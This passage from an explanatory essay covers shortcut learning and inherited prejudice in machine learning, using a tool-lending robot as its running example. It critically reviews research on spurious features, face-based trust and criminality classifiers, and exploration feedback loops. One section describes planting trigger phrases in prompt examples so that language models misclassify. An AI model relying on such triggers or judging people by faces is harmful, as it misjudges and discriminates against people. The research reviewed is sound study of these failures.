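| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Sex | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral to another | Words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

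These results come from networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to minimise average error. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst. The hair-colour network is wrong more often than right in its worst group, but that group is so small that its errors barely affect the average.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a precise definition, under which a feature is spurious if it carries information about the outcome in training that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information once the model is in use. If the core feature is the shift and the shift records are correct, the hood is not spurious, because it adds no information even in training. It becomes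 spurious if the shift records are noisy and conditions later change so that the hood stops predicting lateness. If conditions never change, the hood does not count as spurious, although it is still causally irrelevant and the robot still misjudges hooded day workers.

### Features that are easy to learn

So far the hood has gained weight only when using it reduced the error. Neural networks can also rely on a feature even when the same data contains a better one, because the way they learn favours simple rules, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

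Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this bias with pictures that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half gave the answer. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not affect their answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

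In another experiment, Shah and colleagues used artificial data and counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the two classes needed fewer straight pieces. The simplest feature could predict the class correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the more complex features could predict it every time. The networks still relied on the simplest feature and stopped at about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the networks learned the other features and reached 100%. Using the complex features would have scored better on the training objective, so the problem was in how training searched for a solution. Shah and colleagues designed the data to isolate this effect, and they only hypothesize that spurious features in real data tend to be simple.

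*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract and use it). In an experiment with bird pictures, the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background indicated it. The networks used the background more than an ideal statistical classifier would have. Making a feature more or less available also changed how much the networks relied on it.

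Availability is hard to measure. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing accounts of what makes a feature simple, including that it has a short description, varies slowly across the input, or is easy to read from an untrained network's internal activity. Predictivity and availability also overlap in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label rose. It also found that a shortcut learned early can keep the measure from detecting one learned more slowly.

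For a machine that judges people from video, a hood or a face is probably far easier to pick up than the reasons someone might be late. Simplicity bias can also do harm without any obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model can perform worse on one group simply because that group's examples are more complex to it, even if the data contain equal numbers from each group.

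### Early features that starve the others

A network that learns one useful feature early may never learn the rest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The gradient determines how training changes each parameter to reduce the loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting cases into classes, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. If a model reaches 0.99 on most borrowers from their hoods, those borrowers contribute a fiftieth as much to learning about shifts as they did at the start, when p was 0.5.

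A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), defines the effect mathematically. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i in the data weakens the trained model's response to j. The paper proves that starvation occurs under certain simplifying assumptions, then tests for it by training a network to tell coloured digits from 0 to 4 apart from those from 5 to 9. The colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures, depending on the set, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that classified perfectly by shape could score only 75%.

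Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training pictures but 23.7% on the test pictures, far worse than guessing. The same method reached 73.0% on the test when all the pictures were grey, so the network could learn the shapes. A network trained with a different penalty reached 68.4% on the coloured test pictures. It had still learned the colours, but it had also learned the shapes, which usually outweighed them.

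*Gradient Starvation* compares the problem to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can get every answer right by following the arrows, so training on those pages need not teach it chess. If the arrows also appeared in every future game, relying on them could be helpful, because it could keep the network from learning accidental details. In records of people, though, a shortcut learned early can be harmful even if the true causes are in the data.

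### Small groups that a model memorises

The hair-colour network in the table classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly in every group, including blond men, but it recognised few of the blond men in new pictures as blond. It had memorised the exceptions in its training data without learning what they had in common.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examined how this depends on a model's size. An overparameterised model has more than enough adjustable numbers to fit every training case exactly. The researchers weighted the data so that each group counted equally in training, which should have helped blond men. The smallest hair-colour network misclassified 25.6% of new pictures in its worst group, but networks large enough to fit all the training pictures misclassified more than 60%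 in theirs. Averaged over all pictures, the larger networks were more accurate.

One proposed explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require little memorising. If a spurious feature gives the right answer in most cases, a model can rely on it and memorise the few exceptions. In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst-performing group only when the majority group was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were of equal size, larger models did better even on the worst-performing group.

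When the workshop's shift records are correct, a rule that predicts night workers will be late and day workers will be on time has 12 exceptions among the 100 borrowers. When noise makes a fifth of the records wrong, the best rule based on recorded shift alone has 24 exceptions, the same as predicting that everyone will be on time. A rule that predicts lateness only for hooded borrowers recorded as night workers has about 21. A model that memorises as little as possible would therefore distrust hooded borrowers recorded as night workers but trust bare-headed ones with the same record.

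### Models that fit equally well

Sometimes the records give no basis for choosing between two features. Suppose the robot's records include whether a borrower works nights and whether the returns desk is closed when the borrower's shift ends, and the two have had the same value in every past case. A model can put its weight of 0.7 on either feature, or split it between them, without changing its predictions or error on those cases.

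*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but have learned different things. The paper shows that which of these models training produces can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines, among other things, a network's starting values.

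Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds, and tested how well they judged whether two sentences had similar meanings. The versions' scores all correlated closely with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then took sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and measured how the similarity score differed when "a doctor" was replaced with "a man" or "a woman". They did the same for other occupations and compared these differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some versions to 0.7 in others, and it had little to do with a version's accuracy. Testing one version for this gender association would therefore have revealed little about another version trained the same way.

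A medical example is closer to the workshop's night shift. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using records from 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose this condition from blood tests, and the time and type of test depend partly on hospital routine. For instance, patients who need closer monitoring often have extra tests. The versions performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant, the versions' performance fell by different amounts. Two versions that differed only in their random seed responded to these changes by switching their decisions for mostly different patients.

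A model trained without the time of day predicted just as well on the ordinary test data, so the other models had gained nothing from using it. Underspecification differs in this way from the workshop with noisy records, where dropping the hood raises the average error. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if underspecification is the main problem, restricting what a model may rely on need not make it less accurate on ordinary cases.

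### Shortcuts from examples in a prompt

Large language models can also pick up shortcuts without any training. If a user puts a few solved cases in the prompt, the model treats a new case in the same way. This is called in-context learning. A bank employee might include four old loan applications, two of them from people who defaulted. If both defaulters happened to write in an old-fashioned style, the model might count that style against the next applicant.

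Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this with older models of up to 13 billion parameters. They gave the models four examples of a task such as deciding whether a film review was positive. They added a meaningless word or the sentence "This is a shortcut" to every example with one of the two labels. They then added the same text to new reviews with the opposite label.

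On one set of film reviews, the trigger sentence cut the accuracy of the largest model, OPT-13B, from 96.0% to 62.3%. Shakespearean style also worked as a shortcut. In a test with eight examples, a trigger in one example did more damage than a trigger in four. Adding the trigger only to the examples in the prompt, and not to the text being classified, changed accuracy by less than five percentage points, so the models had learned to treat it as a sign of the label.

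Tang and colleagues' results do not consistently support their conclusion that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. On product reviews, the added sentence lowered accuracy by 35 points for OPT-13B but by 59 points for the much smaller OPT-2.7B.

Examples can mislead a model even when every label is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test from 2023 in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can use the result instead of the odds. The question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. Small models guessed at random, and larger ones did worse than chance. A model that judges people could make the same mistake by treating someone's bad luck as poor judgment.

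*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the wider research on how bad examples in a prompt can lead a model to a shortcut. Good examples can instead show a model which features matter. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had models predict grades from data that included spurious features. Without examples, all the Claude models it tested made worse predictions when they reasoned for longer, as did DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while Qwen3-32B improved. With a few solved cases in the prompt, longer reasoning did not make any model's predictions worse.

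### Whether larger models outgrow the problem

Most of the evidence on training so far comes from small networks that learned a single task. Modern models usually learn from huge collections of text or images first, which could expose them to enough exceptions to weaken a shortcut.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) made the widest recent comparison in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 publicly available models that match images with text on general object recognition, hair colour in CelebA, and a set of artificial pictures called UrbanCars. The last test requires a model to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may both suggest the wrong answer.

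| | Object recognition | Hair colour, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of accuracy with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation of accuracy with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model, other factors held fixed | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The bottom row best separates the effect of size from the effect of training data, which larger models often have more of. Greater size improved object recognition in 25 of 26 comparisons. For the worst group in UrbanCars, it raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in 13, so the average loss of 4.2 points combines large gains and large losses. A buyer who chooses a model for its general accuracy therefore learns little about how it handles several misleading cues at once.

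Models trained on more data tended to do better on all three tests. Sarridis and colleagues also stress selecting data carefully. Models trained on one selected collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% in the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to selection, but the two averages come from different mixes of models. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another selected collection of similar size, averaged only 49.7%. How the data is selected seems to matter, but the study can't show which methods would help with pictures of people.

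None of these models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the largest commercial systems behave. Another study, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns in realistic images and found that even the leading models of the time often relied on them. Additional training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they hadn't seen but somewhat reduced their general performance.

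Multimodal models, which combine text with images or video, may rely too much on the text. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested systems built on five small language models with cases where the text conflicted with the other evidence. The systems followed the text in 53% to 65% of these cases, but solved 63% to 73% of them when the text was removed. Model size made no consistent difference, though the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

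*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on sentence patterns that happened to occur with particular subjects in their training data. The researchers did not study reasoning models, and they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not check those models' training data.

### If it predicts well, why not use it?

An owner might object that the robot's job is to get tools back on time, so any correlation that helps is useful. This is partly right, because using the hood does lower the average error when shift records are noisy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) warns that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy and may affect some groups more than others.

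But the hood stops being useful when conditions change, as they did when day workers put on hoods in the cold. Suppose instead that the returns desk starts opening at night and night workers become as punctual as day workers, so that everyone is late 10% of the time. The table compares four rules that the robot might have learned from correct records before the change.

| Rule learned from the old records | Average squared error before | Average squared error after |
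|---|---|---|
| Predict 24% for everyone | 0.182 | 0.110 |
| Use the hood | 0.171 | 0.121 |
| Use the shift | 0.104 | 0.188 |
| Use whether the desk is closed when the shift ends | 0.104 | 0.090 |

The hood rule is now worse than ignoring all differences between borrowers, though it used to be better. If the robot still refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it turns away 20 hooded people, 18 of whom would have returned their tools on time. The 80 people it lends to return eight tools late, no fewer than if it had refused 20 people at random.

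The shift rule does even worse, although night work did contribute to lateness before. It still predicts that 80% of night workers will be late. Only the desk rule still works, but the robot had no basis for preferring it because the old records didn't show why night workers were late.

Using a model can create conditions that differ from those in its training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks were excellent predictors because they reflected a doctor's judgment, but they would be missing if the system examined patients before a doctor did.

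New records could correct the workshop's rules if the robot still lends to people it has learned to distrust. Until then, someone has to notice that a rule is out of date. An owner who extends the desk's hours has an obvious reason to reconsider a rule about night workers, but no reason to think of a rule about hoods.

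## How human prejudice enters through ratings, photographs and text

So far, the tool-lending robot has learned from a log of returns. Many systems have no such log and learn instead from people's opinions of someone, as recorded in ratings, investments or captions. These labels show whether others trusted a person, but the person may have deserved more or less trust.

### Learning from a clerk's opinion

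Suppose the workshop kept no log, but a clerk wrote down the chance that each borrower would return a tool late. The clerk knows everyone's shift and rates bare-headed borrowers correctly, at 10% for day workers and 80% for night workers. For anyone in a hood, he adds 15 percentage points. If the robot trains on these ratings and has correct shift records, its best model is

predicted risk = 0.1 + 0.7s + 0.15h

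where s is 1 for night work and h is 1 for a hood. When the robot learned from returns, correct shift records reduced the hood's weight to zero. They can't do so here, because the hood influences the clerk even though it doesn't influence lateness.

The usual test, which compares the robot's predictions with the clerk's ratings of other borrowers, would miss the problem. The robot makes no errors on this test, while a model that predicted the true rates would look slightly worse, with an average squared error of 0.0045. Only a comparison with actual returns ranks the two models correctly (the average squared error is 0.104 for the true rates and 0.1085 for the robot), and the workshop has no record of returns.

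Adding more raters reduces only the errors they don't share. If each of n raters gives the truth plus a shared bias β plus independent noise of typical size σ, the average rating is off by β plus noise of about σ/√n. With 100 raters, the noise shrinks to a tenth of σ, but the bias stays the same. Close agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since a shared prejudice also makes people agree.

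### Predicting who will trust whom

Lee, Knox and colleagues (2013), in *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust*, trained a model on labels of this kind. They used data from 112 students at Northeastern University in Boston, who talked in pairs for five minutes and then played the Give-Some Game in separate rooms. Each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept or $2 to the partner if given away. Players decided how many tokens to give and guessed how many they would receive. The number of tokens a player gave was the label for how much that player trusted the partner.

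Coders watched videos of the conversations and noted 21 kinds of behaviour, such as smiling and nodding. From earlier experiments, the team knew that touching the face, touching the hands, crossing the arms and leaning back were together associated with lower giving. None of the four predicted much alone. The final model used how often and for how long both partners made these gestures, along with counts of certain short sequences.

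| Method of predicting the tokens given | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Final model | 0.71 |
| Always guessing two | 0.83 |
| Players' own guesses | 1.00 |
| Guessing at random | 1.46 |

The model and the rule that ignored gestures and always guessed two both predicted more accurately than the human players. More than half of the model's advantage over people (0.17 of 0.29 tokens) could therefore come from information about how much players usually give. The players lacked this information and were too pessimistic, expecting 2.28 tokens on average when the average gift was 2.58. Before the researchers added the sequences, the model's error was 0.74, not significantly better than always guessing two.

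A smaller paper from the same project, Lee, Knox and Breazeal's *Modeling the Dynamics of Nonverbal Behavior on Interpersonal Trust for Human-Robot Interactions* (2013), used seven gestures, adding leaning forward, open arms and arms resting in the lap as signs of higher trust. Its model sorted people into high and low trust with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for always choosing the more common class. The paper did not compare the model with human judges. In the larger paper, adding signs of high trust made the predictions worse.

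These models predict how much trust a person gives a partner, and the label doesn't show whether the partner deserved it. The label can also be used to measure how cooperative the giver was, since a player who keeps all four tokens has been uncooperative. A robot deciding whether to rely on the giver would need it for that purpose. But Lee and colleagues found that removing the partner's gestures from the data hurt the predictions more than removing the giver's own, so much of the model's success seems to come from the impression the partner made.

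One of the earlier experiments shows that gestures can change trust without any change in trustworthiness. Volunteers talked with Nexi, a remote-controlled humanoid robot, which either made neutral gestures or replaced some of them with the four low-trust ones. They rated the robot as less trustworthy when it made the low-trust gestures, and trusted it less in the game, though only its movements had changed. A model trained on the volunteers' choices would learn to distrust crossed arms, and might then distrust someone who crossed their arms because they were cold.

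The link between gestures and trust may not hold outside the laboratory either. The players were students aged about 18 to 22 at one university, and Lee and colleagues expect the model to do worse in settings such as job interviews. *Nonverbal Behaviors “Speak” Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure*, a later study of people working in groups, found that no facial or head movements predicted how much members trusted one another, and its best machine-learning model reached only 66% accuracy. This may be because members knew little about each other at first and gave everyone similar ratings.

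### What a rating of a face measures

People judge faces even when they know nothing about how the person behaves. Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, asked 55 people to describe faces with neutral expressions in their own words, then had 327 others rate the faces on the traits mentioned most often, plus dominance. They analysed the average ratings with principal components analysis, a method for finding the few combinations of ratings that account for most of the differences between faces.

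The first combination accounted for 63.3% of the variation. Every favourable trait, such as "attractive" or "responsible", raised a face's score on it, and every unfavourable one lowered it. Oosterhof and Todorov called it valence, roughly how good or bad the face seems overall. The second, dominance, accounted for 18.3%. Trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.92 with valence, even when the researchers calculated valence without them. A "trustworthy" column in a dataset of face ratings therefore mostly records general approval, and a model trained on it may count good looks as a sign of honesty.

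To find out what in a face produces these ratings, the researchers generated 300 neutral faces on a computer and described the shape of each with 50 numbers. From people's ratings they worked out the direction t in which a face must change to look more trustworthy. They could then alter any face f by an amount δ:

f′ = f + δt

People saw anger in neutral faces that had been altered to look much less trustworthy, and happiness in those altered to look much more trustworthy. This fits Jaeger's suggestion about oversensitive emotion detection, and a model trained on such ratings could learn the same tendency.

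The same two dimensions may not describe all faces or raters equally well. *Social face evaluation* points out that the faces in the original ratings were European. *A data-driven study of Chinese participants' social judgments of Chinese faces* cites evidence that a third dimension, youthful attractiveness, appears under some circumstances.

### What a trustworthy face is worth

Raters have nothing at stake, so their ratings might not reflect how people behave when they have something to lose. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 20 faces from Oosterhof and Todorov's computer model, each in a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version. The faces had no hair or accessories, so investors could respond only to the face itself.

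In the first experiment, 15 people played 40 rounds of a trust game as investors. In each round they could send up to 100 virtual pounds to the person pictured. They sent an average of 61.91 pounds to the trustworthy-looking faces and 43.69 to the others, a difference of 42%. In a later experiment, the researchers paid out real money for one randomly chosen round, and the difference was 40%.

In another experiment, investors saw a summary of each player's behaviour in earlier games as well as a photograph. They sent an average of 67.39 pounds to players with good histories and 20.65 to those with bad ones. Trustworthy-looking faces still attracted 6% more money (45.2 pounds compared with 42.4). The difference between good and bad histories was about 17 times as large as the difference between faces, and a trustworthy-looking face helped players with good and bad histories about equally.

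Rezlescu and colleagues told the investors that the other players were real people at other universities, but the faces came from software and the researchers had made up the histories. Faces therefore had no link to honesty, yet a model trained to imitate the investors would invest more in some players than in others because of their faces. Giving the model every player's history would not remove this preference, because the investors had the histories too and still favoured some faces.

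The same problem can affect records of real decisions. *Decoding the language of first impressions* lists studies in which impressions of faces predicted court decisions, hiring and election results. Rezlescu and colleagues mention research on online lending in which borrowers who looked trustworthy got loans more easily, even when lenders could see their financial details. Those studies can't show that the face itself was the cause, because the photographs often showed more than a face. Still, if a bank trained a model on past approvals instead of repayments, the model might learn its lenders' preferences for certain faces.

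### Whether faces reveal honesty or criminality

This would matter less if people's impressions were accurate. *Understanding evaluation of faces on social dimensions* (2008) says that people make such inferences reliably "despite little evidence for their accuracy". "Reliably" here means that people agree with one another. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* likewise notes that agreement about faces is generally high, but that impressions correlate less strongly with more objective measures of character.

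Some researchers have tried to bypass human impressions by training machines on records of crime. In 2016, Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 photographs of Chinese men, including 730 of criminals, and trained four kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart. The best was right 89.51% of the time, whereas calling everyone innocent would have scored about 61%. They argued that a computer has no "subjective baggages" and that their results supported the idea that criminality can be inferred from faces.

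Critics attributed the classifier's results to the choice of photographs. According to *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the Calling Bullshit course on misleading claims, the pictures of non-criminals came from websites, where people generally want to make a good impression, while the pictures of criminals were ID photographs supplied by police. Two of the facial measurements that separated the groups, the curve of the upper lip and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, change when a person smiles. The classifier may have learned which collection a photograph came from, much as the pneumonia model learned to recognise hospitals.

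Wu and Zhang disputed some of this in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They had cropped the pictures to the face, so the classifiers could not have relied on white collars. They said they had controlled for smiles, though not for fainter differences such as how relaxed a face looked. They and their Chinese students and colleagues thought the non-criminals looked more relaxed, but did not see them as smiling. When they repeated the training with random labels, the classifiers failed, which they took as evidence against overfitting, or memorising chance patterns in a small dataset.

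The check with random labels does not answer the objection about the photographs, because random labels break the link to the photo source as well as to the face. A classifier that relied on the source would therefore also fail with random labels. In their reply, Wu and Zhang strengthened the objection in one respect by admitting that they could not control for social and economic status. Most of the non-criminals' photographs came from organisations such as law firms and estate agencies, and Wu and Zhang expected their classifiers to do worse if they could control for status.

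The labels were also a problem because a conviction records a court's decision, which is closer to the clerk's opinion than to the log of returns. Calling Bullshit cites research, mostly from the United States, in which juries were more likely to convict unattractive defendants. If Chinese courts have a similar bias, a classifier could learn which faces are more likely to be convicted even if facial appearance is unrelated to guilt. Wu and Zhang later called treating convictions as the truth "a serious oversight".

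They opposed any practical use of their classifier, partly because of its error rate. It flagged 89% of the convicted men and 7% of the others. If 0.36% of people are criminals, the figure they used for China, then the chance that a flagged man is one of them is

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

So about 96 of every 100 men flagged would be innocent, even if the reported accuracy held for new photographs.

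Later work repeated the mistake with the photographs. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) discusses several such papers, one of which reported 97% accuracy, and attributes the results to features of the photographs that differed between criminals and non-criminals. An article from McGill University describes the same flaw in a retracted paper from George Mason University, in which the two groups were photographed in different circumstances. People can use such differences too. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* reports that people guessed strangers' social class correctly about 57% of the time from pictures on dating websites, but only 51.5% from pictures taken under standard conditions.

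Some evidence, mostly about behaviour, suggests that meeting someone provides useful information. In the research behind Lee and colleagues' model, people predicted a partner's choices in the game more accurately after a face-to-face conversation than after one by text. But that information comes from movement and voice as well as appearance, so the result is poor support for judging someone from a still photograph.

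Rezlescu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that if some visible feature did reveal honesty, it would have to be hard to fake, or dishonest people would copy it. Bone structure is harder to fake than clothes or hairstyle. The argument doesn't show that any such signal exists, and the researchers don't claim that it does. A convincing case would need photographs taken under identical conditions, a record of what people did that didn't depend on how others reacted to their faces, and a plausible explanation of how bone structure and honesty came to be linked. The studies of criminality lack the first two.

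### Teaching first impressions to a face-recognition network

A system can learn what people think of others even if those opinions are wrong. Researchers tested whether FaceNet, a standard face-recognition network, could pick up first impressions. FaceNet turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers, and the researchers trained a second model to predict impressions of six traits, including trustworthiness, from those numbers.

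The researchers used two sets of computer-generated faces. One contained 75 varied faces that software had altered step by step to look more or less trustworthy, competent and so on. The other contained 300 random faces that students had rated. The model's predictions of trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.98 with the labels on altered faces it had not seen in training. But when the researchers trained it on altered faces and tested it on random ones, the average correlation across the traits was only 0.32. When the model only had to sort faces into trustworthy and untrustworthy, it was right 95% of the time for altered faces and 46% for random ones.

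The high score is less impressive than it looks. The labels for the altered faces were the software's settings, not individual ratings, so the model was mainly estimating those settings. Each original face also appeared in many versions, so the training data included other versions of the test faces. When the model judged how competent real American politicians looked in photographs, its judgments had no significant correlation with human judgments of the same photographs.

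Networks may still learn human prejudice, despite the poor results on random faces. The students agreed closely about those faces, so there was a pattern to learn. But FaceNet is trained to tell individuals apart, and it may discard details that affect first impressions. Its numbers grouped different versions of the same face together, however trustworthy the software had made them look. The researchers also had few ratings of random faces for training, and they say a larger collection of real faces might give a different result. Their findings may not apply to a company that trains all the layers of a network on millions of human ratings.

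### Captions and other text

Ratings come with a heading, so the developer knows what the numbers represent, but captions and web pages mix facts with impressions without labelling which is which. When someone writes a caption describing a man in a hood as "suspicious", the word gives the writer's impression, but a model that learns to match images with text receives it in the same form as a caption describing him as holding a ladder. Training moves the numbers that represent a picture closer to those that represent its caption, so after many such examples the numbers for hoods can end up closer to those for "suspicious".

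Language models can acquire a similar association without pictures. In most of their initial training, they learn to predict the next piece of text, and the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that 50 news reports mention a hooded man borrowing a tool, and in 40 of them he keeps it. The best prediction for the next such report is an 80% chance that he keeps the tool. This may be a good estimate for news reports but a poor one for actual borrowers, because newspapers rarely report that someone returned a tool.

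Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested a version of the idea that text labelling a belief as a mistake protects a model from adopting it. They used two older language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, and put the descriptions of human behaviour in the prompt. They studied economic choices, not judgments of people.

The researchers first told the models about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a guaranteed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other. When copying people's preference did not lower the expected payoff, 37.5% of the simulated participants took the guaranteed sum if it was in the favoured currency but not if it was in the other. When copying halved the expected payoff, 17% did so.

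Next, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would do this if the currencies were equal, so the choice no longer suggested that people had a favourite. The models still copied it to a similar extent, and every GPT-4o answer treated it as evidence that people preferred Tenits. This resembles the mistake of judging a person's character by an outcome that had another cause, such as the closed returns desk.

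The quality of the evidence also had little effect on the models. In another experiment, they read a report about people who were either reluctant or willing to risk losing money in a bet, and then chose bets themselves. Their choices shifted towards the behaviour described by about the same amount whether the report covered 10,583 people or 43.

The final experiments used real research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A value of 1 means equal weight, and 2 means that a loss counts double. With no research in the prompt, GPT-4o's value was 1.09. It rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a review that put the human average at 1.96, even though the review treats loss aversion as a bias. With an abstract reporting 1.07, the value was 1.04. Qwen's values differed in the same direction but much less, at 1.17 with the first abstract and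 1.05 with the second. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its value was 1.52 with the first and 1.08 with the second.

Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become self-fulfilling in language models. The last experiments support this less strongly than the others, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that followed this instruction literally had little to use except information about how people behave. The currency experiments contained no such instruction, so they are better evidence of copying. None of the experiments shows that a model trained on articles about prejudice becomes prejudiced. But they give a reason to test what happens when a lending assistant retrieves a paper like Rezlescu and colleagues', which reports a 42% premium for trustworthy-looking faces, just before it assesses an applicant's photograph.

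## How a learner without prejudice can form one from its own decisions

Biased ratings and captions pass other people's prejudice on to a learner. But a learner can also form its own from accurate records if its decisions determine which records it gets.

The tool-lending robot finds out whether someone is punctual only by lending to that person, so it learns nothing when it refuses. If the returns desk starts opening at night and hooded borrowers become as punctual as everyone else, a robot that refuses all of them will never see a return that contradicts its rule. In the sticker game, by contrast, Pepper could reject a person's advice and still learn whether the advice was right, so an informant it distrusted could win back its trust. In welfare investigations, an authority that checks only the people its model suspects has the opposite problem, because it learns little about those it trusts.

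### What one late return can do

Suppose a new workshop serves four groups of borrowers, and members of every group return 90% of tools on time. The robot starts with no opinion of any group, but it stops lending to a group after the first late return. It begins by lending one tool to each. The chance that all four come back on time is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance that the robot shuts out at least one group at first contact is

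1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

The robot applies the same rule to everyone and records every return correctly. It still has about a one in three chance of ending its first round with a group it will never lend to again, only because one borrower's return happened to be poor.

No workshop could keep such a harsh rule for long. If the robot kept lending to the remaining groups, there would be a 58% chance of at least four late returns within 40 loans, and by then it would be refusing everybody. Milder rules have a subtler version of the same fault. Suppose the robot gives each group a second loan only if the first tool came back on time, and uses the share of punctual returns as its estimate. The estimate is 1 in 81% of cases, 0.5 in 9% and 0 in 10%, which averages 0.855. If every group had received two loans, the average would have been 0.9, the true rate. The estimates are too low on average because a second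 loan can lower a high first score, but a group with a low first score never gets the second loan that could raise it.

Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, describe earlier research on this pattern, which psychologists call the hot-stove effect. It may explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who wrongly believes that others can't be trusted avoids them, and so loses the chance to learn that they can be. Some participants in Chang and colleagues' trust game tended to avoid Latino partners after a single bad round with one.

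### Exploration and exploitation

A group can lose out even if none of its members ever does anything wrong. Suppose that four people, one from each group, come to the counter each time and the robot has only one tool to lend. After s punctual and f late returns from a group, it estimates the group's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so every group starts at 0.5. It always lends to the group with the highest estimate, and if there is a tie, it stays with the group it last lent to.

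The robot chooses the first group arbitrarily. If that group returns the tool on time, its estimated reliability rises to 2/3 while the others stay at 1/2, so the robot lends to the same group again. It will switch only if late returns ever outnumber punctual ones. If the group's true on-time rate is 90%, the chance of that is 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. In the other eight cases out of nine, the robot lends only to that group forever. It ends up estimating that this group is about 90% reliable and that the others, which have never borrowed a tool, are 50% reliable.

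The result depends heavily on the robot's starting estimate. If that estimate were 95% for everyone, the robot would eventually try all four groups, because the first group's record would settle near 90% and the untried groups would then look better.

Researchers call this problem the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploiting means choosing whatever has worked best so far, and exploring means trying something else to learn about it. Each loan produces both a result and information, and a learner that optimizes only the next result will gather too little information. The standard mathematical version is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out and tries to win as much as possible over many rounds.

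### Four equal groups in an invented city

Always picking the group with the highest estimate is a poor strategy for bandit problems, which could explain the robot's prejudice. Bai et al. therefore used Thompson sampling, which has mathematical guarantees of good performance. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each group's success rate instead of a single estimate. Each round, it draws one random value from every distribution and picks the group with the highest draw. Groups it knows little about have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw and get another chance.

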